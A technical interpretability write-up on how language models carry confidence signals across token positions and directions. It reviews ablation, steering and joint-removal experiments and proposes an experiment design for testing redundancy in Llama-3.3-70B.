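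A probe could also decode confidence at the token after the newline, where steering, patching and ablation all had no effect. Counting the places where a probe succeeds would therefore overstate the number of routes.

### Cutting the links between tokens

The best evidence for parallel routes comes from attention blocking, which stops information from passing directly from one token to another. The experimenter sets the attention weight between the two tokens to zero in every head, over a chosen range of layers. This removes the link between the tokens but leaves the signal stored in their vectors in place.

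Kumaran and colleagues used two prompts. The long one, with the ten classes, puts more than a hundred tokens between the newline and the colon. The short one asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and leaves only a few tokens between them. The table shows how often the first token of the model's reply changed.

| Prompt | Link removed | Replies changed |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Colon cannot read the token after the newline (control) | About 10% |
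| Long | Colon cannot read the question or answer | About 10% |
| Long | Colon cannot read the newline | No detectable effect |
| Long | No later token can read the newline | 20% |
| Long | No later token can read the last answer token | 50% |
| Long | Only the newline can read the last answer token | 20% |
| Long | No later token can read any answer token | 70% |
| Long | Only the newline can read the answer tokens | 40% |
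| Short | Colon cannot read the token after the newline (control) | About 10% |
| Short | Colon cannot read the question or answer | About 10% |
| Short | Colon cannot read the newline | About 21% |
| Short | Newline cannot read the answer | About 20% |

In the long prompt, cutting the link from the colon to the newline has no effect, but stopping every later token from attending to the newline changes 20% of replies. The tokens in between must therefore carry information from the newline to the colon. The short prompt has few such tokens, and cutting the direct link alone changes about 21% of replies, twice the control rate. This cut had the largest effect when it covered layers 30 to 36. Stopping the newline from attending to the answer had the largest effect at layers 22 to 28, which fits a signal that moves from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

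This shows that the signal can travel directly or through the intermediate tokens, but not that both routes operate at once in the long prompt. Testing that would require blocking only the intermediate tokens from attending to the newline. If this had no effect, either route would be enough, but if it changed 20% of replies, the direct link would be unused. Kumaran and colleagues do not report this test. The comparison between the prompts is also inexact, because one asks for a phrase and the other for a digit.

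A separate set of routes bypasses the newline. Hiding the newline from later tokens changes only 20% of replies, compared with 50% for the last answer token and 70% for the whole answer. If all the information about the answer passed through the newline, hiding the newline would change as many replies as hiding the answer. The newline still carries much of this information. When only the newline can attend to the last answer token, the share of replies that change falls from 50% to 20%.

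These figures allow a rough version of the joint-removal test. Treat the newline as one route and everything that bypasses it as another. Closing both changes 50% of replies, closing only the newline route changes 20%, and closing only the others changes 20%. The interaction is

I = 50 − 20 − 20 = 10 percentage points.

Subtracting the control rate of 10 points from each figure gives an interaction of 40 − 10 − 10 = 20. The interaction is positive with or without this subtraction, as expected if each route can partly substitute for the other. The same calculation for the whole answer also gives 10 without the subtraction and 20 with it. However, each reply is counted only as changed or unchanged, and this kind of threshold can make additive contributions look redundant.

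It is less clear what information the other routes carry. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the colon does not compute confidence from scratch, because blocking its attention to the question and answer has no more effect than the control. But most of the intermediate tokens in the long prompt come after the request for a rating, and they can also attend to the answer. Some of them could evaluate the answer in response to the request and pass the result to the colon. The model would then use a stored evaluation and a separately computed new one, rather than two copies of one signal. Kumaran and colleagues describe storage as the dominant mechanism and allow for others.

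They also warn that blocking the link between two tokens changes nothing if the information has already moved between them in an earlier layer, so a null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. This applies particularly to the short prompt, where each block covered only 12 consecutive layers.

The steering, patching and ablation results at the newline also held in Qwen 2.5 7B, and patching gave similar results when Gemma answered mathematics and general multiple-choice questions. The full set of attention-blocking results is available only for Gemma.

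### Confidence along a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so a confidence signal could be stored in many more places. Kumaran and colleagues tested one such model, Magistral Small 24B, by giving its reasoning and answer back to it and asking for a confidence class. When they corrupted the question, reasoning and answer, restoring the original activations at the newline after the answer recovered a substantial part of the stated confidence, as in Gemma. But when they replaced the newline's activations with an average in otherwise intact runs, the confidence reports changed no more than in the control. Ablating the colon still disrupted the reports.

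Probes could decode confidence more easily as the reasoning trace progressed, and about as easily at its last token as at the newline. The researchers infer from this that the signal can reach the colon directly from the trace when the newline is missing.

Magistral probably does use the newline normally, because swapping in a newline vector from another question shifted the stated confidence towards that question's level even with the reasoning intact. This happened mostly when a high-confidence vector replaced a low-confidence one. A toy model shows how a swap can have an effect when ablation has none. Suppose the newline and the reasoning trace each contribute +1 if Magistral is sure and −1 if it is unsure, and Magistral states high confidence when the sum is above −0.5. The threshold is below zero because Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain".

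| Question | Intact | Newline averaged (0) | Newline swapped | Both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | −2, low | −1, low | 0, high | 0, high |
| Sure | 2, high | 1, high | 0, high | 0, high |

Averaging moves the newline halfway to the opposite value, and the trace keeps the reply the same. Swapping moves the newline all the way, which is enough to change the reply on a question the model is unsure about. Averaging both the newline and the trace would also change the reply, but this has not been tested on Magistral. The researchers inferred the redundancy from probes and did not remove the two together.

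Other studies confirm that uncertainty can be read along reasoning traces. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes to judge a model's intermediate answers from the last-layer activation at the end of each passage. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured how uncertainty changes over a trace and found that this profile predicts whether the final answer to a mathematical or logical problem is correct.

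The confidence that a probe can read from a model's hidden states may differ from the confidence the model states. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, placed a probe between the chain of thought and the answer in Qwen3-14B. On trivia questions, the probe's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. The probe worked from early layers onwards and best at about 60% to 65% of the network's depth. But it was much better at recognising which questions the model could answer than at picking the right answer from several attempts at the same question. Such a signal could appear at many tokens simply because the model can draw on the question at each one, so deleting the signal in one place would leave its source intact.

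*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) trained a much smaller model, with 3 million parameters, to solve number puzzles by trying moves and backtracking. A probe predicted whether the model's final answer would be correct, with an AUC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace. Steering along directions from probes, differences in means or direct optimisation for correct answers did not reliably improve the model's reasoning. The steering test measured success at the puzzle rather than stated confidence, so it does not contradict the Magistral result. It does show that a signal can be easy to read throughout a trace without giving an experimenter much control over the outcome.

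Confidence can also reach the output through the model's written reasoning. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that DeepSeek R1-32B's stated confidence became much more informative when they made it reason at length before answering. A separate model that read the reasoning could reconstruct very similar confidence scores. If the reasoning contains "I'm not sure" or lists three rival answers, the model can read those words and compute its uncertainty again. Removing a direction while the model states its confidence would leave that text in place. To remove this route, an experimenter would have to intervene while the model writes its reasoning, or edit the text.

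### Removing two positions at once

In a follow-up to the Gemma study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) did the joint removal that the first study lacked. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers and asked it to reply "Y" if an answer was correct and "N" otherwise. Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers measured how well it told them apart with d′, which is 0 if the model approves right and wrong answers equally often and grows as the two rates diverge.

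On 1,000 questions, corrupting the answer tokens lowered d′, a measure of the model's ability to detect errors, from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline activation at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, so the newline was sufficient to recover about 74% of the lost ability. Restoring the last answer token at layer 15 recovered all of it. A probe on the newline also predicted the model's verdict with an AUC of 0.986 before the model had seen the request to check its answer.

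But ablating the newline alone had almost no effect at any layer. On their own, this result and the probe would suggest that the newline contains information that goes unused. The researchers then ablated the newline and the last answer token together, in Gemma and in Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows d′ in the layers where the difference was clear.

| Model and layer | Intact | Newline ablated | Last answer token ablated | Both ablated |
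|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 27 | 1.20 | Within 0.06 of intact | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 28 | 1.20 | Within 0.06 of intact | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 15 | 1.44 | Within 0.14 of intact | 0.93 | 0.45 |

At layer 27 in Gemma, ablating the last answer token lowers d′ by 0.38 and ablating both lowers it by 0.89. Even if the newline alone accounts for a loss of 0.06, the interaction is

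I = 0.89 − 0.38 − 0.06 = 0.45.

Ablating each position alone therefore misses about half of the joint effect. In Qwen, it misses at least 34%. This is the most direct evidence that two positions in a language model can substitute for each other in a judgement about its own answer.

In Gemma, ablating both the last answer token and the newline causes extra loss between layers 25 and 29, but the extra loss is gone by layer 30. Before layer 25, ablating the last answer token alone does so much damage that ablating the newline as well adds little. By layer 30, the signal has probably reached later tokens, since restoring the last token of the prompt works best at layer 35. A researcher who ablated both positions at layer 30 would therefore see no extra loss and might wrongly rule out redundancy.

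Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge a serious complication. The last answer token also carries the answer itself, and a model can't evaluate an answer without information about what it is. The joint effect might therefore come from losing two sources of information about the answer's content, only one of which also carries an evaluation. The earlier swaps show that the newline carries confidence as well as content, but no similar test separates the two at the last answer token.

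The result also differs from that for stated confidence, where ablating Gemma's newline position caused some disruption. How much ablating one position disrupts a model seems to depend on the task in the prompt.

### Where the routes meet

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against backup routes. They studied why Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B state high confidence in wrong answers. They measured this as the average logit of numbers from 70 to 99 minus the average logit of numbers from 0 to 30, at the token where the model is about to state its confidence. They compared runs in which the model rated its own wrong answer with runs in which the correct answer replaced it.

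Removing the 3,000 most important connections between components, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers. Zhao and colleagues reason that substantial backup pathways would have preserved the preference. In Qwen, ablating the ten most important components together had an effect of 8.5 on one dataset, while their separate effects added up to 20.3. This is the opposite of the pattern in the error-detection experiment, and is consistent with components that pass a signal along a chain or overlap in what they do.

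The two findings are compatible. The component ablations were at the final token, where the model computes its reply, so every route has to end there. In Gemma, too, ablating the colon in late layers disrupts stated confidence, however many routes lead to it. Removing 3,000 connections at once could also close several parallel routes. The large effect shows that little remains outside the circuit, but the circuit may contain more than one route. The models in the circuit study are also much smaller than Gemma 3 27B. The researchers selected cases where supplying the correct answer sharply lowered confidence, so their circuit may be specific to overconfidence.

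### From positions to directions

All the removal experiments in Gemma, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral delete whole activations or cut whole links, rather than just one direction. This matters because one token's vector holds many signals. At the newline in Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues found one direction that predicts the model's verdict on its answer and another that predicts how reliably it can recall the fact. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.007, but replacing the vector with its average removes both.

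A model can carry confidence at several token positions and still represent it along only one direction. Deleting one direction throughout the model would block every route if the last answer token, the newline and the intermediate tokens all used that direction, but it would leave most routes open if each position used its own.

The published results do not show which of these is true of Gemma. In *ChainSearch*, the directions for final-answer correctness stayed most similar from one position to the next in attention heads and were less stable in the residual stream, where researchers usually delete them. If the directions for uncertainty in larger models shift in the same way, a direction fitted at one token would only partly match the signal at the next.

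## How can redundancy be told apart from a direction the model does not use?

If adding an uncertainty direction changes a model's decisions but deleting it does not, redundancy could be the reason. The model may already carry another copy of the signal, or a backup may become active when the direction is deleted.

Other explanations involve no redundancy. If the researchers estimated the direction badly, deleting it leaves most of the real signal in place. The direction may also track uncertainty without any later component using it. Very strong steering can push activations outside their normal range and trigger computations that never otherwise occur. If the behaviour was already very rare or very common, its rate could change substantially only one way. An experiment with too few questions can also miss a real effect.

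Some of these explanations can be true at the same time. For example, if the direction is a by-product and the steering was very strong, deleting the direction has no effect, but steering with it still works. The table shows what each explanation predicts for three further experiments. A "natural amount" of steering means steering by no more than the ordinary difference between sure and unsure questions.

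| Explanation | Steering by a natural amount | Thorough deletion of this direction alone | Deletion together with other carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing copies | Strong effect | Weak effect | Far more than the sum of the separate effects |
| Active backup | Strong effect | Weak effect, but strong if the backup is held at its usual value | Far more than the sum |
| Badly estimated direction | Weaker than with a better estimate | Strong effect after a better estimate | Little extra loss after a better estimate |
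| By-product | No effect | No effect | Same as deleting the other carriers alone |
| Steering too strong | Weak effect | Weak effect | About the sum |
| Floor or ceiling | Strong effect in one direction only | Strong effect on questions with middling rates | Unclear until the questions change |
| Too few questions | Strong effect | Unclear until there are more questions | Unclear until there are more questions |

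### Swapping natural values

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested directions using only values that occur on ordinary inputs. They paired questions about names known to the model with questions about unknown names. Installation copies the component along a direction from the unknown name to the known one, and removal does the reverse. They divided each effect by the natural contrast, which is how much more often the model abstains on unknown names than on known ones.

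In Llama 3.1 8B, the natural contrast in abstention was 44.75 percentage points over 400 pairs. Installation reproduced 89% of it, or about 40 points, while removal eliminated only 7%, or about 3 points. Several explanations for this difference can be ruled out. Excessive steering is not the cause, because the installed values were natural. Abstention had plenty of room to fall and the sample was large, so neither a floor effect nor a small sample explains the weak effect of removal. If the direction were a by-product that the model does not use, installation would not have produced the 40 points.

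A poor estimate of the direction is harder to exclude. It can make a single signal produce the same asymmetry as two copies, even though both swaps move the signal equally far. Suppose the real signal is 0 for known names and 1 for unknown ones, the model abstains above 0.4, and each swap moves the signal only halfway. Installation then raises the signal to 0.5 and causes abstention, while removal lowers it to 0.5 and the model still abstains. Che and Li also edited only one token at one layer, so the information may have survived elsewhere.

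A third test, rescue, is more informative. Researchers edit an earlier layer to lower both the signal and the rate of abstention, then restore the direction's original value later in the model. If the model has two complete copies of the signal and the edit disables both, restoring one should bring back nearly all the abstention. If the direction is a by-product, restoring it should have no effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the direction reversed 26% of the effect, which fits neither prediction well. Che and Li suggest that later components could compensate in ways that make both removal and rescue understate the direction's role.

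The corresponding direction in Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern, with 0.27 for installation, 0.61 for removal and 0.09 for rescue. Such directions therefore do not always have a strong effect when installed and a weak one when removed.

### Steering outside the normal range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but influences behaviour under an intervention. Che and Li looked for this problem in the direction for unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. On 400 questions, the direction's activation had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. The original steering raised it to about 118.

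Che and Li repeated that steering and saw abstention rise from 33% to 79%. On a second set of questions, they changed the value along the direction only at the last token of the name. Setting the value to 15.5, near the top of its ordinary range, raised abstention from 37.0% to 38.5%, while setting it to 118 raised abstention to 49.0%. Most of the published steering effect therefore does not show that the model uses the direction in this way.

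This does not fully overturn the original conclusion, because Ferrando and colleagues also found far fewer refusals after removing the direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Che and Li's removal at a single token eliminated only 0.07 of the natural contrast. The difference could come from how widely the direction was removed, or from side effects of editing so many matrices.

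Keeping activations close to ordinary ones is a sensible precaution, but the model may still not be working normally. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models and kept them inactive on all the test prompts. They then tried to identify which of the interventions that produced the expected answer had worked through a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, using distance from the nearest natural activation to identify them gave an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

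Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream, which restricted later neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with the same output and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test had an AUC of 0.82 or more when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ordinary range, but it was much less reliable when only the combination of their values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their ordinary range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task when the search for a direction excluded the main carriers of the signal.

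### Behaviours with no room to move

If a model abstains on 5% of questions, steering can raise the rate by up to 95 percentage points, but deleting the direction can lower it by only 5. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports that steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence raised abstention, while steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model rarely abstained to begin with. The opposite limit appeared in Itai and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen3-4B already refused every harmful test request, so adding the refusal direction could not raise the refusal rate.

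To avoid this, researchers can choose questions on which the intact model abstains about half the time. They can also record the difference between the logits for abstaining and answering, which can change even if the decision does not.

### Is the signal really gone?

If deleting a direction has little effect on the model's judgements, the first test is to train a new probe on activations recorded with the deletion in place. The old probe can't be reused because it reads along the deleted direction, so it would fail even if the signal survived elsewhere. The new probe also needs questions that weren't used to find the direction.

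*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* shows that a random-direction control can fail to detect overfitting. Removing three fitted directions out of 4,096 dimensions lowered a classifier's accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8% on the data used to fit them, while removing random directions had no effect. On held-out data, removing the fitted directions changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the earlier drop came from overfitting.

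Later layers and tokens need new probes too. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) deleted a direction that a probe used to recognise memorised text at one layer of the small model Pythia-70M. The probe's signal fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at that layer, but partly persisted at the next layer and partly recovered at the one after. The model still recited the text, and the average probability of each token fell by at most about 11%.

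The partial recovery doesn't show that the rebuilt signal caused the recitation. If a new probe finds a signal of uncertainty at a later token, the researcher still has to test whether the model uses it. If neither a linear nor a nonlinear probe finds such a signal and the model still abstains as before, the deleted direction was probably a by-product that the model didn't use.

### Deletion at every layer and token

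The next step is to delete the direction at every layer and token. Che and Li did this with a direction for refusing instructions in Gemma 2 2B, using the same 100 prompts throughout. Deleting it everywhere lowered refusal by 45 points, compared with 5 points when they set its component to zero at only one layer and token. The single-location experiment alone would have greatly understated the direction's effect.

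Deleting one direction at every layer can still miss much of the signal if the direction changes between layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked 17 concepts through 29 models and compared each concept's difference-in-means direction at the beginning and end of its main region of layers. The average cosine similarity was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97. Deleting a direction with a similarity of 0.285 to the one in use at some layer removes only 0.285² ≈ 8% of the signal there.

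Researchers should therefore estimate a separate direction at each layer, with the deletions at earlier layers already in place. This is not always necessary, since Jalal-Kamali removed most of the sidestepping in Llama-3.3-70B by deleting one direction from all 80 layers. But if deleting a single direction fails, a change in the direction from layer to layer is a simpler explanation than a backup pathway.

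### Further directions and random controls

If the behaviour survives the first deletion, researchers can delete further directions one at a time, training a new probe after each deletion. The behaviour should fade gradually if the encoding is distributed, persist until the last copy is deleted if there are several complete copies, and never change if the directions are by-products that the model does not use.

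Each deletion needs to be compared with the deletion of a random subspace that has the same number of dimensions, because removing many directions may itself damage the model. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) uses this control for directions that change how models describe their attitude to risk. Removing the other families of directions together eliminated one family's steering effect, while removing a random subspace of equal size preserved 99% of it. The families therefore shared the components that produced the effect and were not independent carriers of it.

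Equal size is a weak standard, however, because deleting a random direction barely changes the activations. A random direction in d dimensions has an expected squared overlap of only 1/d with any given direction, which in Llama-3.3-70B is 1/8,192, or about 0.01%. In Henry's experiments, deleting a concept's direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. Henry notes that the ratio between the two effects grows with the width of the model because of this small overlap alone, and bases his conclusion on the concept direction having a larger effect than every random one.

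A better control changes the activations as much as the real deletion does. Researchers could choose random directions along which the activations vary by a similar amount, or fit directions to shuffled labels. They should also check that the control changes the model's output. In Jalal-Kamali's first test, deleting a random direction altered 42 of the 50 responses but hardly changed how often the model sidestepped.

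Random directions sometimes restore almost as much performance as the chosen one. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), researchers impaired a model's spatial reasoning with an ablation at layer 5, then added a direction back at layer 6. The chosen direction restored 8.0 points. Twenty-two random directions of the same length restored 6.8 points on average, with a spread of 6.8, so the researchers do not claim that the recovery depended on the chosen direction.

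A weak result also needs a positive control, an intervention at the same place that is known to work. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) includes one for models that control robots. A probe could recover how far an outside disturbance had rotated the robot, and the researchers tested whether the model used the probe's direction to turn the robot back. They steered along this direction, erased it, and compared the results with 20 random edits of the same size. As the positive control, they steered along the direction that represents the target's location, to check that an edit at the same token could change the turn at all. In a further test on one model, swapping only the rotation direction reproduced at most 0.2% of the effect of a mirrored input, while swapping the rest of the activation reproduced 1% to 24%, depending on the dataset.

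### Joint removal

To test whether two directions suspected of carrying uncertainty information can replace each other, the researcher removes them separately and together, then subtracts the two separate effects from the joint effect. A clearly positive result, called a positive interaction, is the main evidence for redundancy, because removing a direction the model does not use adds nothing to the effect of removing one it does use. Deleting directions one after another does not show which of them can replace each other.

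*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of six neurons that help a model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The researchers switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones, which is 0 when they are identical. Removing any one of the six left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing a particular pair raised it to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20.

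The interaction for that pair is at least 0.65 − 0.07 − 0.07 = 0.51. Some of this would appear without redundancy, because doubling a small change in the logits roughly quadruples the KL divergence. The result also comes from a model from which most of the alternatives had already been removed. In another group of neurons, which copies earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so redundancy varies widely even within one study.

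Finding the second carrier is the hard part. Llama-3.3-70B has 5,120 attention heads (64 in each of 80 layers), which form about 13 million pairs. Gong and colleagues' method needs only about 10,000 measurements, two per candidate head, with and without the known carrier in place. In GPT-2 small, the method identified the known backup heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score computed from the intact model alone.

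A joint deletion can also fail for technical reasons. Henry deleted concepts at several depths at once in three models. In two, this always removed less of the concept than deleting it at the best single depth, while in Qwen2.5-7B it removed more in 13 of 16 cases. Henry points out that the first deletion changes the later activations, so a direction estimated in the intact model may no longer fit them. Researchers should re-estimate the second direction after the first deletion before concluding that a joint deletion has no extra effect.

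### What changes after the removal

A positive interaction can result from either standing copies or a backup. To tell which, researchers have to check whether the suspected carrier becomes more active after the first deletion, then repeat the deletion while holding the carrier at its value from the intact model. Gong and colleagues ran the second test in GPT-2 small. After removing the name movers, they fixed the heads their method had selected at those heads' original outputs, and the model's preference for the right name fell sharply.

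The model's weights can suggest which components to test. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction that a core neuron writes matches the directions that later components read. Across 81 components in four models, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.73 with how strongly each component responded to the core. The measure does not show whether a component supports or opposes the core's signal, so it cannot replace joint removal.

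### Has the deletion broken the model?

Removing several directions at once can damage a model so badly that it stops abstaining. Suppose deleting two directions reduces abstention from 80% to 20%. If the model's accuracy on four-option questions stays near 70% in a separate run that does not allow abstention, the deletions were probably selective. If accuracy falls to 26%, the model is guessing, and the drop in abstention is weak evidence about its use of uncertainty.

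The scoring should also separate answers, abstentions and unusable replies. A model that repeats one word does not abstain, so a script that only checks for refusals would count the deletion as a success. Itai and colleagues tracked such failures in their steering experiment and excluded the early layers, where interventions often made the text degenerate. The same checks should apply to the random control, which ought to damage general performance about as much as the real deletion without changing abstention.

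### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a model abstains on 82% of questions, the baseline rate in Aaliyan's experiment, and researchers test n different questions with and without a deletion. The 95% margin on the difference is about

1.96 × √(2 × 0.82 × 0.18/n).

The 95% margin of error on the difference in abstention rates is 15 percentage points with 50 questions in each condition and about 5 with 500. If deleting the direction really lowers abstention from 82% to 72%, an experiment with 50 questions per condition will detect the change only about one time in five.

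Asking the same questions in both conditions reduces the margin of error, because the margin then depends on how many decisions change. When Che and Li set the direction for unknown names to a high natural value, 18 of 400 questions changed from an answer to an abstention and 12 changed the other way. Abstentions rose by a net 1.5 points, with a margin of 2.7. With different questions in each condition, the margin would have been 6.7. Their interval runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so they can say that any increase was small, not just that they did not detect one.

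Large effects can be detected with fewer questions. In Jalal-Kamali's first test on 50 prompts, the deletion stopped the model from sidestepping on 14 and made it start sidestepping on 2. In the second test, the numbers were 18 and 0. Both results were statistically significant.

The interaction is harder to measure than the effect of removing one carrier because it combines four rates: with the model intact, with each carrier removed alone, and with both removed. If all four rates have about the same variance, the margin of error is √2 times as wide as for a single difference. It is about 21 points with 50 questions per condition and 7 points with 500. Without pairing, a margin of 5 points would take about 900 questions per condition. An experiment large enough to detect the effect of removing one carrier may therefore be too small to show redundancy.

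### Ablation as a necessity check for probes

Researchers usually validate a probe's direction by showing that it detects a behaviour and that steering along it changes the behaviour. A 2026 proposal would add ablation as a necessity check, requiring that deleting the direction at every token also change how often the behaviour occurs, with a confidence interval for the change that excludes zero. Under this proposal, researchers would not treat a direction that fails the check as a means of controlling the behaviour.

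This check is useful because a direction can pass the other two tests without playing any part in the model's normal behaviour. The probe for memorised text worked well, but the model still recited the text without the probe's direction. Without this check, anyone who used such a probe to control a model would discover the problem only when the control failed. The check can also expose a poor estimate of a direction. In the proposal's tests on refusal and on flattery of the user, the difference-in-means direction sometimes failed where the logistic regression direction passed, and vice versa.

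Removing a direction that the model uses may still not change its behaviour, because the model may have a substitute for it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) rejects single-feature ablation for this reason and uses steering, which still works when other directions carry the same signal. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers had linked to it. This is only weak evidence of redundancy, because ablating features that the model does not use would give the same result.

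The error-detection experiment in Gemma 3 27B provides a better objection. The newline after an answer would have failed a necessity check, but ablating it together with the last answer token suggested that it mattered. A strict rule would therefore have discarded a position that probably contributes to the judgement.

Whether the check is fair depends on the researcher's aim. A failure is decisive if the aim is to suppress a behaviour by deleting one direction, because the behaviour survives whatever the reason. A researcher who wants to find out what the model uses has reason to look for other carriers after a failure, and only a null result from a well-powered joint test counts strongly against the direction. A requirement that the interval exclude zero is also hard to meet in small experiments. With 50 questions per condition, it would reject most directions whose deletion lowers abstention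 by 10 points.

Passing the check is not conclusive either, because a deletion that damages the model can change any behaviour. The random control and the test of general ability are therefore as important for a direction that passes as for one that fails.

### An experiment for Llama-3.3-70B

An experiment to explain why steering and removal have different effects in *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* would start with 500 questions on which the model's answer logits are close together and 500 on which they are far apart. For each question, the model would choose between answering and delegating to the same teammate. The main outcome would be the difference in delegation rate between the two sets, because removing a direction can eliminate the influence of uncertainty without changing the average rate.

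The researchers would first take the natural value of the direction v from questions the model is uncertain about and copy it into questions the model is sure about. If delegation did not rise, the published steering effect would probably depend on unusually large pushes along v. They would then delete v at all layers and tokens, estimating it separately for each layer, and train new probes on other questions. If a better estimate of v were enough to remove the gap, a poor estimate would explain the original weak result.

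If the gap survived, the new probes and Gong and colleagues' method would supply a second candidate, w, which might be a direction or a group of components. The experiment would then delete v alone, w alone and both together, and compare these with random deletions that change the activations by the same amount. It would also delete v while holding w at its usual values. Suppose the intact model delegates 60 percentage points more often on uncertain questions. The table shows how many points of this gap would remain under each explanation.

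| Explanation | v deleted | w deleted | Both deleted | v deleted, w held | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v and w are standing copies | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| w is a backup for v | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| v and w each carry half | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| v is a by-product and w drives delegation | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Neither drives delegation, or a third carrier can replace both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

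Real results would fall between these extremes, but the sample is large enough to tell the extremes apart. Even without pairing, the margin of error on the interaction would be at most about 12 points. The last row is the least informative outcome. If it occurred, the researchers would need to search for a third carrier with v and w both deleted.

The model's accuracy without the option to delegate should stay about the same in every condition. The researchers should also run the whole design separately on each task, because the published results show that removal affected some tasks more than others. On tasks where removal did little, the interaction should be large if the model has redundant pathways. If the model does not use v on those tasks, the interaction should be close to zero and copying natural values of v should not change delegation.
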